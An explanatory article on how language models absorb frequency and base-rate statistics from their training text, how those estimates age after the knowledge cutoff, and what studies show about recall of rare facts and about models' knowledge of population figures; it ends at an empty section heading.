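# Outdated Statistics in Language Models and Their Effects on Behaviour

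## What a frozen model stores about how common things are

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text, and in the process picks up statistics about how often words occur, how often people repeat a given claim and, less directly, how common things are in the world. These statistics go out of date. If most of a model's training text comes from years when few people drove electric cars, it will probably underestimate how many people drive them today. Estimates like this shape the model's answers to ordinary questions, such as how likely constant tiredness is to be a sign of diabetes. The filters that companies tuned on past traffic to catch harmful requests contain similar estimates.

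A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn an input into a prediction. Developers set the weights mainly through pretraining, in which a computer works through the training text, or corpus, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the words that follow. *Scaling Efficient LLMs* (2024) describes the procedure briefly. Post-training then turns this "base" model into an assistant. The weights almost always stay the same after release, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. A product can still give the model today's date or search results as input without changing the weights.

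### From text frequencies to probabilities

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) includes the example "The food was", after which a model might give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

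Now suppose that the words "She poured herself a cup of" occur 100 times in the corpus, with "tea" next in 70 cases and "coffee" in the other 30. Pretraining scores the model's predictions with a penalty known as cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. Giving that word a probability of 1 costs nothing, giving it 0.5 costs 0.69, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.61. If the model puts probability q on "tea" and the rest on "coffee", its average penalty over the 100 cases is

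loss(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

An even split, q = 0.5, gives a loss of 0.69, and moving to q = 0.7 lowers it to 0.61. Putting still more probability on the likelier word raises the loss again, to 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99, because each of the 30 cups of coffee then adds a large loss. The slope of the curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7.

The individual adjustments lead to the same result. Each "tea" in the corpus raises the model's score for "tea" in proportion to 1 − q, and each "coffee" lowers it in proportion to q. The average adjustment is proportional to 0.7 − q, so it raises the score when q is below the frequency of "tea" in the text, lowers it when q is above, and is zero when the two are equal.

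As Saunshi and colleagues explain, a model minimises cross-entropy on any text only if its predictions match the text's conditional frequencies in every context that occurs. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives the example of the prefix "The United", which has several possible continuations. At convergence, the model's probability for each one should equal the share of the time it follows the prefix across the whole corpus. Even then, the loss does not fall to zero. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies its minimum, 0.61 in the tea example, as the conditional entropy, meaning the unpredictability of the text itself.

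Real models only approach this ideal. Most long stretches of text occur only once, so a model has to carry over frequencies from similar passages, which share the same weights. Saunshi and colleagues add that limits on optimisation, data and what a network can express keep a model from reaching the exact optimum. The errors may also be biased in one direction. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows theoretically that, in recommender systems built on the same kind of network, small differences in frequency can grow into disproportionate differences in what the system recommends.

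A model's probabilities are usually judged by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives 70% confidence for every answer and gets 70% of them right, even though its confidence does not help identify the wrong ones.

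There is a good argument that pretraining produces calibration as a by-product. If a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should not miss such easy improvements. Only part of their argument is fully proved, but their experiments fit it. Across four model families and four sets of questions, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, while post-trained models and models that wrote out their reasoning first were not.

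Post-training is therefore a complication, because nearly everyone uses post-trained models. It does not erase the corpus frequencies. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, developers reward good answers while keeping the model close to its base version. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this as redistributing probability within what the model had already learned in pretraining. It is hard to tell from published figures how much this disturbs calibration in current products. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of the nine recent model families they checked.

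Even perfect calibration of this kind would only make the model match its training text, because the pretraining loss compares the model's predictions with that text. In the example, 70% is how often "tea" follows a certain phrase, not the share of hot drinks that are tea.

### Base rates, rare words and repeated claims

Three different quantities go by the name of "how common something is", and a corpus treats them very differently.

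A base rate is the share of a population that has some property, such as the share of 45-year-old women who have diabetes. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) call knowledge of base rates probabilistic knowledge and distinguish it from factual knowledge, such as the capital of England. A question about the sex of a computer science graduate in the United States has a distribution of answers rather than a single true one. The models they tested reproduced such distributions poorly.

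A word's rarity in a corpus doesn't by itself show that the thing it names is rare. The thing may instead be new, or people may have used to call it something else. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) observe in *Mind the Gap* that "COVID-19" had a probability of zero in any text from before late 2019. In one of their news collections, about 27% of the distinct words in each month's articles had never occurred in the period that supplied the training text.

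A model's estimate of how common something is may also depend on how often people repeat a claim about it. If a thousand web pages carry the sentence "one new car in ten is electric", the count reflects how widely the sentence spread, and most of the copies may come from one press release. Old copies also stay online after the figure has changed. A model's estimate of the share of electric cars might be based on that sentence, on scattered mentions of individual cars, or on both, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

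Text is a poor sample of the world because people write about what they find noteworthy, a tendency called reporting bias. Motorcycle crashes may be more common than plane crashes, but plane crashes get far more news coverage, an example that *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) takes from earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme. Writers also tend to leave out what is typical. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that they mention colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more generally that how often language describes an event does not reliably predict how often the event happens.

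### Three gaps between an estimate and the present

A model's estimate of a base rate can go wrong in three ways. The learning gap is the model's estimate minus the frequency in its training text. The reporting gap is that frequency minus the true base rate at the time of training. The ageing gap is the base rate at the time of training minus today's. The three gaps add up to the total error because the intermediate terms cancel.

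In an example with invented figures, 10% of the new cars sold in a country were electric when the model was trained. Electric cars were more newsworthy than petrol ones, so they made up 16% of the new cars described in the training text. The model's estimate of the share is 18%, and the true share is now 20%.

| Gap | Calculation (invented figures) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Learning gap: model minus text | 18% − 16% | +2 points |
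| Reporting gap: text minus world then | 16% − 10% | +6 points |
| Ageing gap: world then minus world now | 10% − 20% | −10 points |
| Total error: model minus world now | 18% − 20% | −2 points |

Anyone who checked this model against current sales figures would find its estimate two points low and would probably be satisfied. The estimate is close only by luck, because the press exaggerated a trend that later grew to about the level the press had suggested.

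When gaps offset each other by luck, correcting one can make the model less accurate. Suppose the developers adjust their old text until the cars in it match the market of the time, which removes the reporting gap. If the learning gap stays at +2, the model now answers 12%, and its total error rises from 2 points to 8. If the developers instead change nothing and the true share climbs to 30%, the error grows to 12 points, and the earlier check would not have revealed this risk. For a falling share, the same reporting habits would cause a large error from the start. If the true figure fell from 20% to 10% while the learning and reporting gaps stayed at +2 and +6, the model would answer 28%, which is 18 points too high.

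A model's learning gap can cancel part of the reporting gap rather than add to it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models amplified reporting bias, but this one found that PaLM and GPT-3, which were very large for their time, overcame some of it.

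A model and a survey are not enough to measure the gaps separately. Measuring the learning gap requires a count of the training text, which many developers keep private. The ageing gap is easier to measure because it does not involve the model. Two editions of the same survey are enough, provided one knows which year to use for the earlier edition.

### What a cutoff date covers

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Some vendors publish this date, but they do not all define it the same way. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's documentation page for a model released that September, lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most complete and dependable. Both are June 2026 for this model, but for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 the reliable knowledge cutoff is February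 2025 and the training data cutoff is July 2025. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for its own model, gives a single date, 30 April 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data ends in September 2025 while its post-training data runs to May 2026. It found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot, though a model's release date sets an upper limit.

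A model's knowledge of a subject may end well before the stated cutoff of its training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. The paper gives the hypothetical example of someone who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

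A model's knowledge can end well before its stated cutoff or extend past it. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dated American financial facts. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the same quarter as its stated cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but it did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021, ten quarters earlier. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 200 multiple-choice questions about each month's financial news and looked for the month when accuracy reached its lowest level. For GPT-6 Astra that was June 2026, so some of its knowledge extended past its stated April cutoff.

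Knowledge also tends to thin out gradually. Li and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and didn't reach its lowest level until the following June. For questions about market movements it reached that point in March 2026, and for economic data and policy in August. So "then" is a range of dates, which differs by subject. The range also extends far back, because a corpus holds decades of older pages. If "then" means the world at the cutoff, some of what looks like a reporting gap will really be the effect of old text, which pulls the frequency back towards earlier years.

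### Kinds of change after training

The ageing gap covers change in a single number. Statisticians have more precise terms for change in systems that assign labels Y (such as fraudulent or honest) to inputs X (such as card payments). Dataset shift is any change in how inputs and labels occur together. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definitions of its main forms.

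Prior shift is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), while the examples within each class, P(X|Y), look the same. For example, card fraud might double while thieves keep buying the same things in the same shops. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the right label for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose habits change with the seasons while fraudsters keep using their old methods. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a lender adopting a new loan policy. An application that should have been approved last month may now have to be rejected.

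*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that prior shift and covariate shift can overlap unless they are defined carefully. The type of shift also depends on the task. If electric cars go from 10% to 20% of sales, a system that guesses from a short description whether a car is electric faces a prior shift. A model that answers the question "What share of new cars are electric?" faces a concept shift, because the correct answer to the same question has changed.

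Prior shift is easier to correct than concept shift. As *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, Bayes' theorem gives the correction for prior shift if the new class proportions are known. For example, a payment might be of a kind that is 20 times as common among frauds as among honest purchases (the figures are again invented). If 1% of all payments are fraudulent, the chance that this one is a fraud is about 17%. If the share of fraud rises to 5%, the chance is about 51%. A system that was well calibrated at the old rate and still outputs 17% can be corrected with a few lines of arithmetic. Correcting for concept shift requires fresh examples, because the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way.

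## How word and fact frequency shapes what a model learns

How often a name appears in a model's training text can affect answers that should not depend on it. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose data is public, mentions France about 212 million times and Brazil only 67 million. A model that picks the more familiar name will answer France when asked "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model that always picks the country named first will give the same answer.

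In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used questions like this one to find out when in training a model relies on each shortcut and when it starts to use the countries' real areas.

### Familiarity, position and the right answer

The researchers trained small models from scratch, each with 163 million parameters (weights), on two passes through roughly a billion tokens of text. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from ordinary web text alone, so the researchers mixed in artificial sentences of the form "among the two countries A and B, the larger country is", completed with the right name.

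Every 200 training steps, researchers tested the model on pairs of countries, with each pair in both orders, and recorded which name the model gave the higher probability. They also counted how often each country had appeared in the training text up to that step, combining variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States".

They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an either-or outcome, to the model's choices. It predicts what the model will choose, whether or not the choice is right. The probability that the model picks the first country is

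p(first) = σ(b + w₁ ln(count of first / count of second) + w₂ ln(area of first / area of second))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant b captures a preference for the first or second position. Swapping the two countries reverses the sign of both logarithms but leaves b as it was, which is why the researchers asked every question both ways round.

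When France is compared with Brazil, the log ratio of their mentions is about +1.15 and the log ratio of their areas is about −2.74. Positive weights on the two would therefore move France's probability in opposite directions. In an invented example where w₁ is 1 and the other two numbers are zero, the formula gives France a probability of 76%, equal to its share of the two countries' mentions. If w₂ is 1 and the others are zero, France gets 6%, its share of their combined area.

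To see which of the three predictors mattered most at a given moment, the researchers removed one at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. If it predicted 90% of them with the counts and 75% without, the counts would score 15 points.

The familiarity score rose first, peaking at step 200 and fading by step 1,000. The model then mostly picked a position, regardless of which country was there. Finally, the true areas became the main influence on its answers. Familiarity is a reasonable starting point because larger countries do get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), and a model can learn how common a name is long before it learns anything about area.

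### What happened when the training data changed

The researchers first varied the share of artificial comparison sentences from 0% to 1%. This hardly changed the familiarity phase, but it did change what came after it.

| Share of comparison sentences | After the familiarity phase |
|---|---|
| 0% and 0.01% | The model goes by position until the end and never learns the task |
| 0.1% | A shorter position phase, then true areas from about step 2,500 |
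| 1% | No position phase; true areas within the first 1,000 steps |

A model could in principle do well at 1% by memorising the answer for each pair. To check this, Chan and colleagues trained another model, leaving out the comparison sentences for a random fifth of the pairs. The true areas came to predict the model's choices about as well on those pairs as on the rest.

A second experiment kept the comparison sentences at 0.1% and evened out how often each country occurred. In ordinary text, a few names are extremely common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The most common country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the least common in the original mixture, and 11 times as many in the most even one. With even web text, the familiarity phase became much weaker. When the comparison sentences were even as well, the phase nearly vanished and the model learned to use the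 true areas earliest.

This is good evidence that uneven frequencies cause the familiarity phase, because the phase shrank when the researchers made the frequencies more even. But to even out the mentions they had to choose different documents, with fewer about American politics, for instance, and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar, so the change in subject matter could also have contributed. The details also depend on the task. Evening out the artificial sentences mattered more when the question was which of two people was born later than it had for countries, possibly because ordinary text rarely mentions any one person.

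The bias toward common names never fully disappeared. Late in training, the models still did better on pairs where the right answer was also the more common name.

The same order of phases appears in much larger models. The researchers ran their regression on saved versions of OLMo-2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text with no added comparison sentences. On country areas, the two smaller models never got past the position phase. The 13-billion-parameter model started using true areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens. By the end of training, the largest model answered about 85% of these questions correctly. For 9% of the pairs, though, it picked the wrong country in both orders, which a preference for one position can't explain.

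The task used nine kinds of comparison, such as film revenues and university endowments, and each could ask for the larger or the smaller item, giving 18 versions. At the earliest saved version of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, familiarity was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more familiar name is usually wrong, so the model was evidently not showing early signs of real knowledge. Nobody retrained OLMo-2 on a more even corpus, however, so at this scale the link with frequency remains a correlation, though it matches the results of the small experiments.

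Countries rarely change size, and the study did not look at quantities that go out of date. But suppose a young company has recently overtaken a famous rival in sales. Decades of old pages would mean the rival is still mentioned far more often, and a leftover preference for the familiar name would push the model towards the outdated answer.

### Frequency and the recall of facts

Producing a fact from memory is harder than choosing between two names, and the evidence on it goes back further. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues linked models' success at numerical reasoning to how often the terms involved occur in pretraining text. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2023 studies of factual recall. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents that mention the relevant person or thing, and Mallen and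 colleagues found that models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects.

More recent work can count how often facts appear in training data more carefully, because more training corpora are now public. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models trained on a known collection of 97 million web documents. For each question, they searched the collection for documents containing the answer and used a second language model to discard coincidental matches. They then grouped the questions by how many documents remained. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five.

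The smallest nanochat model, with 561 million parameters, showed no such increase, but it answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so there was little variation in accuracy for frequency to explain. When Gu and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the larger models did far better and their accuracy depended less on frequency, though it was still highest for answers that were common in training.

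Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris". Late in training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the chance of a correct answer was 0.93.

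That number overstates how predictable individual facts are. Liu and colleagues predicted that the model would get a fact right if it appeared in more than a certain number of documents, and wrong otherwise. Even with the best cut-off for each language, the predictions were right for between 60% and 84% of facts. The cut-offs ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, though some of this variation is a counting problem, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French. In every language except English, the model correctly answered well over a hundred facts below the cut-off. The researchers attribute most of these to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. A count in one language can therefore badly understate how much a model has read about something.

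### Frequent facts that models lose

Simple counts also miss indirect mentions. On a page about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, the team may be called "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", and a search for the full name misses most of these. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other things mentioned throughout the English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions, and trained models of up to a billion parameters on it. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer best predicted whether a model could answer a question. It was a better predictor than counts of either one alone, and better than the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, which earlier studies had often used.

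Gottesman and colleagues also tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had gained or lost. Common facts did better overall, but the model lost 5.2% of the facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and gained 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. Both gains and losses were more frequent among common facts. Some of this may be noise, since a fact counted as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, and a question about someone's religion or country has few plausible answers. But they also found a possible reason. Among the most common facts, those the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out, rather than as "he" or "the 47th president".

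Frequency also affected how easily a prompt could override a learned fact. The researchers gave the model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked it to complete "The capital of France is". The model was less likely to follow the false statement when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in training. Updating a model through its prompt is therefore less likely to work when the new fact contradicts a very common old one.

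### How much frequency matters next to size

Larger models need fewer examples, and Smith and colleagues tried to put numbers on the trade-off. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + constant)

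where P is the number of parameters and S the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for the topic's unknown frequency in the training text. In the steep middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raise quality by about 11 percentage points, while a model with ten times as many parameters gains about 35. A small model would need more than a thousand times as much text on a topic to make up for a tenfold difference in size, if the fit holds that far. Size and frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

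Large models still do worse on rare topics. The largest open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 works.

A model that fails to answer questions about rare facts may never have stored them, or may have stored them but be unable to retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for each possibility using facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall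 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Letting the model reason before answering helped most with the obscure facts, narrowing the gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5.

The strongest models have stored most rare facts, at least those in Wikipedia, contrary to the older idea that such facts are missing. But Calderon and colleagues chose facts that don't change over time, so their results can't show whether a model that has stored both an old fact and its replacement will retrieve the right one.

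None of these studies of recall changed how often a fact occurred and retrained the model. Common facts also tend to be easier to guess and to concern better-documented subjects, and either could explain part of the pattern. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of this problem by testing the same fact with its two names in either order. One OLMo-2 model recognised that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Across four two-way relations, including marriages and shared borders, models recognised a fact more readily when the much more common name came first. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. The difficulty of the fact can't explain this result, because the fact is the same in both orders.

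Smith and colleagues note that a direct test would require pretraining models while varying how often a subject occurs, independently of model size. Even without such a test, it seems likely that frequency causes better recall. How much of the difference in recall it accounts for in a large commercial model is unknown.

### What rarity does to confidence

A model would be easier to trust if it became less confident whenever it had little evidence. Something like this happens for single tokens. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* measured LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right.

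In that 2026 paper, LLaDA's average confidence is 0.68 for the rarest group of tokens and 0.88 for the most common. Much of this gap is justified, since it is easy to guess where a word like "the" belongs.

With whole answers the warning often disappears, because the model can replace the rare answer with a common one. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain how training encourages this in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A fact's average effect on the weights is proportional to how often the fact occurs, so rare facts contribute little and later text can easily undo their effect. A model can also often lower its loss by predicting something generic. In their example, a model may describe a person born in 18th-century France as a peasant. That is a sensible guess given the base rate, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted to know about that particular person,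 and the reader can't tell from the sentence that it is a guess.

The invented references that Smith and colleagues collected show the same pattern. Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model, produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared confidence with accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models' average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the name they picked, but their accuracy was 45% when they picked the least popular names and 3% when they picked the most popular. The 3% depends on how often a famous name was the right answer in this test, so it does not show how often models err in everyday use. The flat confidence is more worrying, because a user could not have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the right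 choice was "none of the above", the models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

The way a product picks its words can make rare facts even less likely to appear. Badhe and colleagues point out that many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. Suppose a system keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If the correct but rare name has a probability of 4% and ranks below several more common names that already add up to 90%, the system will never print it, however many times the user asks. An outdated claim that appears more often in the corpus than its replacement has the same advantage as those common names.

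### Words that were rare in training and common later

Suppose a word was new when developers collected a model's training corpus and made up one in a million words, but now makes up 20 in a million. Where the context doesn't help predict the word, a model that has learned its frequency in the corpus gives it a probability of one in a million. Each time the word occurs in such a context, the model's loss is higher by ln 20, or about 3, than that of a model trained on today's text.

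Besides predicting rare words poorly, a model may have learned little about what they mean. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025), in *LongTail-Swap*, tested this in 16 small models trained on 10 million or 100 million words. They took pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", swapped the two nouns, and checked whether the model gave the original sentences a higher probability. On this test of meaning, where guessing would score 50%, the models trained on 10 million words were about 32 percentage points less accurate for the rarest words than for the most common. Models trained on the larger corpus also handled a word better than models that had seen it equally often in the smaller one, presumably because they understood more of the words around it.

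Tokenization also puts rare words at a disadvantage. Developers choose which strings get their own token largely by how common they are, and Badhe and colleagues note that rare names and words are split into many fragments. The token list normally stays fixed after training, so a word that later becomes common is still split.

*KoAGE* (2026) tested commercial models on new Korean words. Given just the word, they could define 34.7% of those from before their knowledge cutoff and 11.1% of those from after it, presumably by working out some of the later ones from their parts. Each of five models could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, however capable it was in general. A word coined a few months before the cutoff falls within the vendor's advertised dates, but people have had little time to write it down.

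Context makes up for some of this. A single sentence using the word raised the share of correct definitions by about 20 points, although about two-thirds of the words from after the cutoff still went undefined. Models did much better at choosing the sentence where a missing word belonged,

 with 83.3% correct even for words from after the cutoff. They also managed this for 85.9% of the words that they couldn't define, so a multiple-choice test can make a model's vocabulary look more up to date than it is. A content filter that has to judge new slang from a short message gets neither a list of options nor, in many cases, a helpful sentence around the word.

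## How well models know real population figures

Checking whether a model has a base rate right requires comparing its answer with a count of real people. Plečko and colleagues built a benchmark for this from ten American datasets, most from 2022 or 2023. The datasets include the Census Bureau's survey of jobs and incomes, several federal health surveys, the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances and the FBI's arrest statistics.

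The benchmark has 169 tasks. Of these, 75 concern how one thing varies with another, such as diabetes with age. The other 94 concern yes-or-no outcomes in groups defined by two to five characteristics, such as home ownership by age, sex and education.

### Two ways of asking for a probability

Researchers have to infer a model's estimate of a base rate from its answers, because nobody can read it directly from the weights. The result depends on how they ask.

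One method is to give the model the survey's own question, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with A for yes and B for no. The researchers use the probabilities the model gives to the two letters, not the answer it would print. If "A" gets 0.01 and "B" gets 0.03, with the rest spread over other tokens, they take the model's estimate to be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models can give one letter a higher probability regardless of its meaning, so the researchers also swap the labels and average the results.

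The other method is to ask the model directly: "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" The model chooses among 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty ranges of five points each. The researchers take its most likely choice and use the midpoint of the range, so "0%–5%" counts as 2.5%.

The first method assumes that a model's uncertainty about one person matches the share of people who would say yes, but the two can differ. A model that treats the question as a quiz might put nearly all its probability on "no", which is the best guess about a single 16-year-old but a poor estimate of that share.

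The probabilities that models state can also depend on the order of the questions. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, described a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They told the models that one of the two had just performed surgery and asked how likely it was that this person was the doctor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 100% in all 210 sessions when it first had to estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. When that question came last, its median answer was 95%. The order of the questions had a large effect on GPT-4o too.

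### How the benchmark turns answers into scores

For each group of people, Plečko and colleagues add up the differences between the model's percentages and the survey's, ignoring their signs. They then average over the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If D is this average distance from the truth, the score is

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − D(model) / D(baseline))

The baseline is meant to represent no knowledge. One candidate baseline gives every answer the same probability, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second candidate answers 0% for everyone if the outcome applies to at most half of the population and 100% for everyone otherwise. The formula uses whichever candidate is closer to the truth. The researchers also allow for sampling error in the surveys, so a model can get full marks without matching the survey figures exactly.

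Suppose that 15% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana (an invented figure). A model that answers 25% is off by 10 points on both "yes" and "no", so D is 0.20. A guess of 50% has a D of 0.70 and a guess of 0% has a D of 0.30, so the model's score for this age is 100 × (1 − 0.20/0.30), or about 33.

Estimates of rare things score poorly on this scale. If the true rate is 1%, a flat 0% is off by one point, so a model that answers 2.5% scores zero, although most people would call that a good estimate. In the direct format, the researchers record 2.5% when the model picks the correct range for a rate this low. For any group with a true rate below 1.25%, even the best available option does no better than the 0% baseline.

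### What the models scored

The best open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, had these average scores out of 100:

| Tasks | Survey question | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| 75 tasks with one characteristic | 22 | 41 |
| 94 tasks with two to five characteristics | 17 | 33 |

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better than the open models on 63 of the harder tasks, which the researchers selected to limit the number of queries. Answering every question with the average for the whole population, whatever the person's age, sex or income, would score 46 on those tasks, higher than either OpenAI model. Plečko and colleagues note that if they had used this rule as the baseline, every model's score would have been close to zero. They conclude that current models lack robust knowledge of real-world distributions.

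The strength of this conclusion depends on which baseline is used to represent knowing nothing. The rule takes the correct population average from the survey itself, while the models have to supply it from memory. The average is also hard to beat where groups differ only a little. A model's estimates could correctly show diabetes becoming much more common with age and still be less accurate than the rule because their overall level is a few points off. The best models did beat the two baselines that contain almost no information, so the claim in the paper's abstract that language models "do not contain" this knowledge goes too far.

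For someone using a model, though, the comparison with the average matters more. The woman with constant fatigue who wants to know her risk of diabetes would, on average, get a more accurate estimate from a single national figure that ignores everything about her than from one of these models.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) reached a similar result with a baseline that predicts the survey average for every group. Models were more accurate than this baseline in only 7 of 164 combinations tested. In 134 of the 164, the models captured some of the pattern of differences between groups, but this seems not to have been enough to make up for their other errors.

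Language models understate some differences between groups and exaggerate others. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), four models invented workers in a range of occupations. Official figures show men earning a median of about $7,000 more than women in the same occupation, but the median gap in the invented data was zero. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models also understate how much everyday norms differ between cultures, and partly misrepresent those differences. By contrast, the two models in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) slightly exaggerated how healthy people in Colorado are, though they correctly showed that people in Mississippi are less healthy. Both also greatly underestimated the share of people with no health coverage.

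Plečko and colleagues checked several possible explanations for the low scores. Models trained to follow instructions did about as well as their base versions or slightly better, so post-training is probably not the main cause. Most models did only slightly worse on tasks that mention sex or race, where developers may have trained them to avoid stereotypes.

The researchers also tried to teach the statistics to two small models. They took 2,500 people from each of two health surveys, had another model write a short biography of each person, and trained the small models on the biographies. This should help if a model learns frequencies from text, but the gains were small and inconsistent, and some scores fell. The test was small, however, since dividing 2,500 biographies by age, sex, race and education leaves few in each group.

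Web access didn't raise scores either. The researchers let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all of them again. This is limited evidence against web search, because scores can't go below zero, so an estimate could improve a great deal and still score zero if it was worse than the baseline. The tasks also asked for detailed breakdowns, such as marijuana use by education, race and sex, which a quick search may not find.

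A bigger limitation is that all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the open ones were small even then. Nobody seems to have published scores on this benchmark for models released in 2026, so the figure of 46 doesn't show whether today's strongest models would beat the average.

### Published figures and unlisted ones

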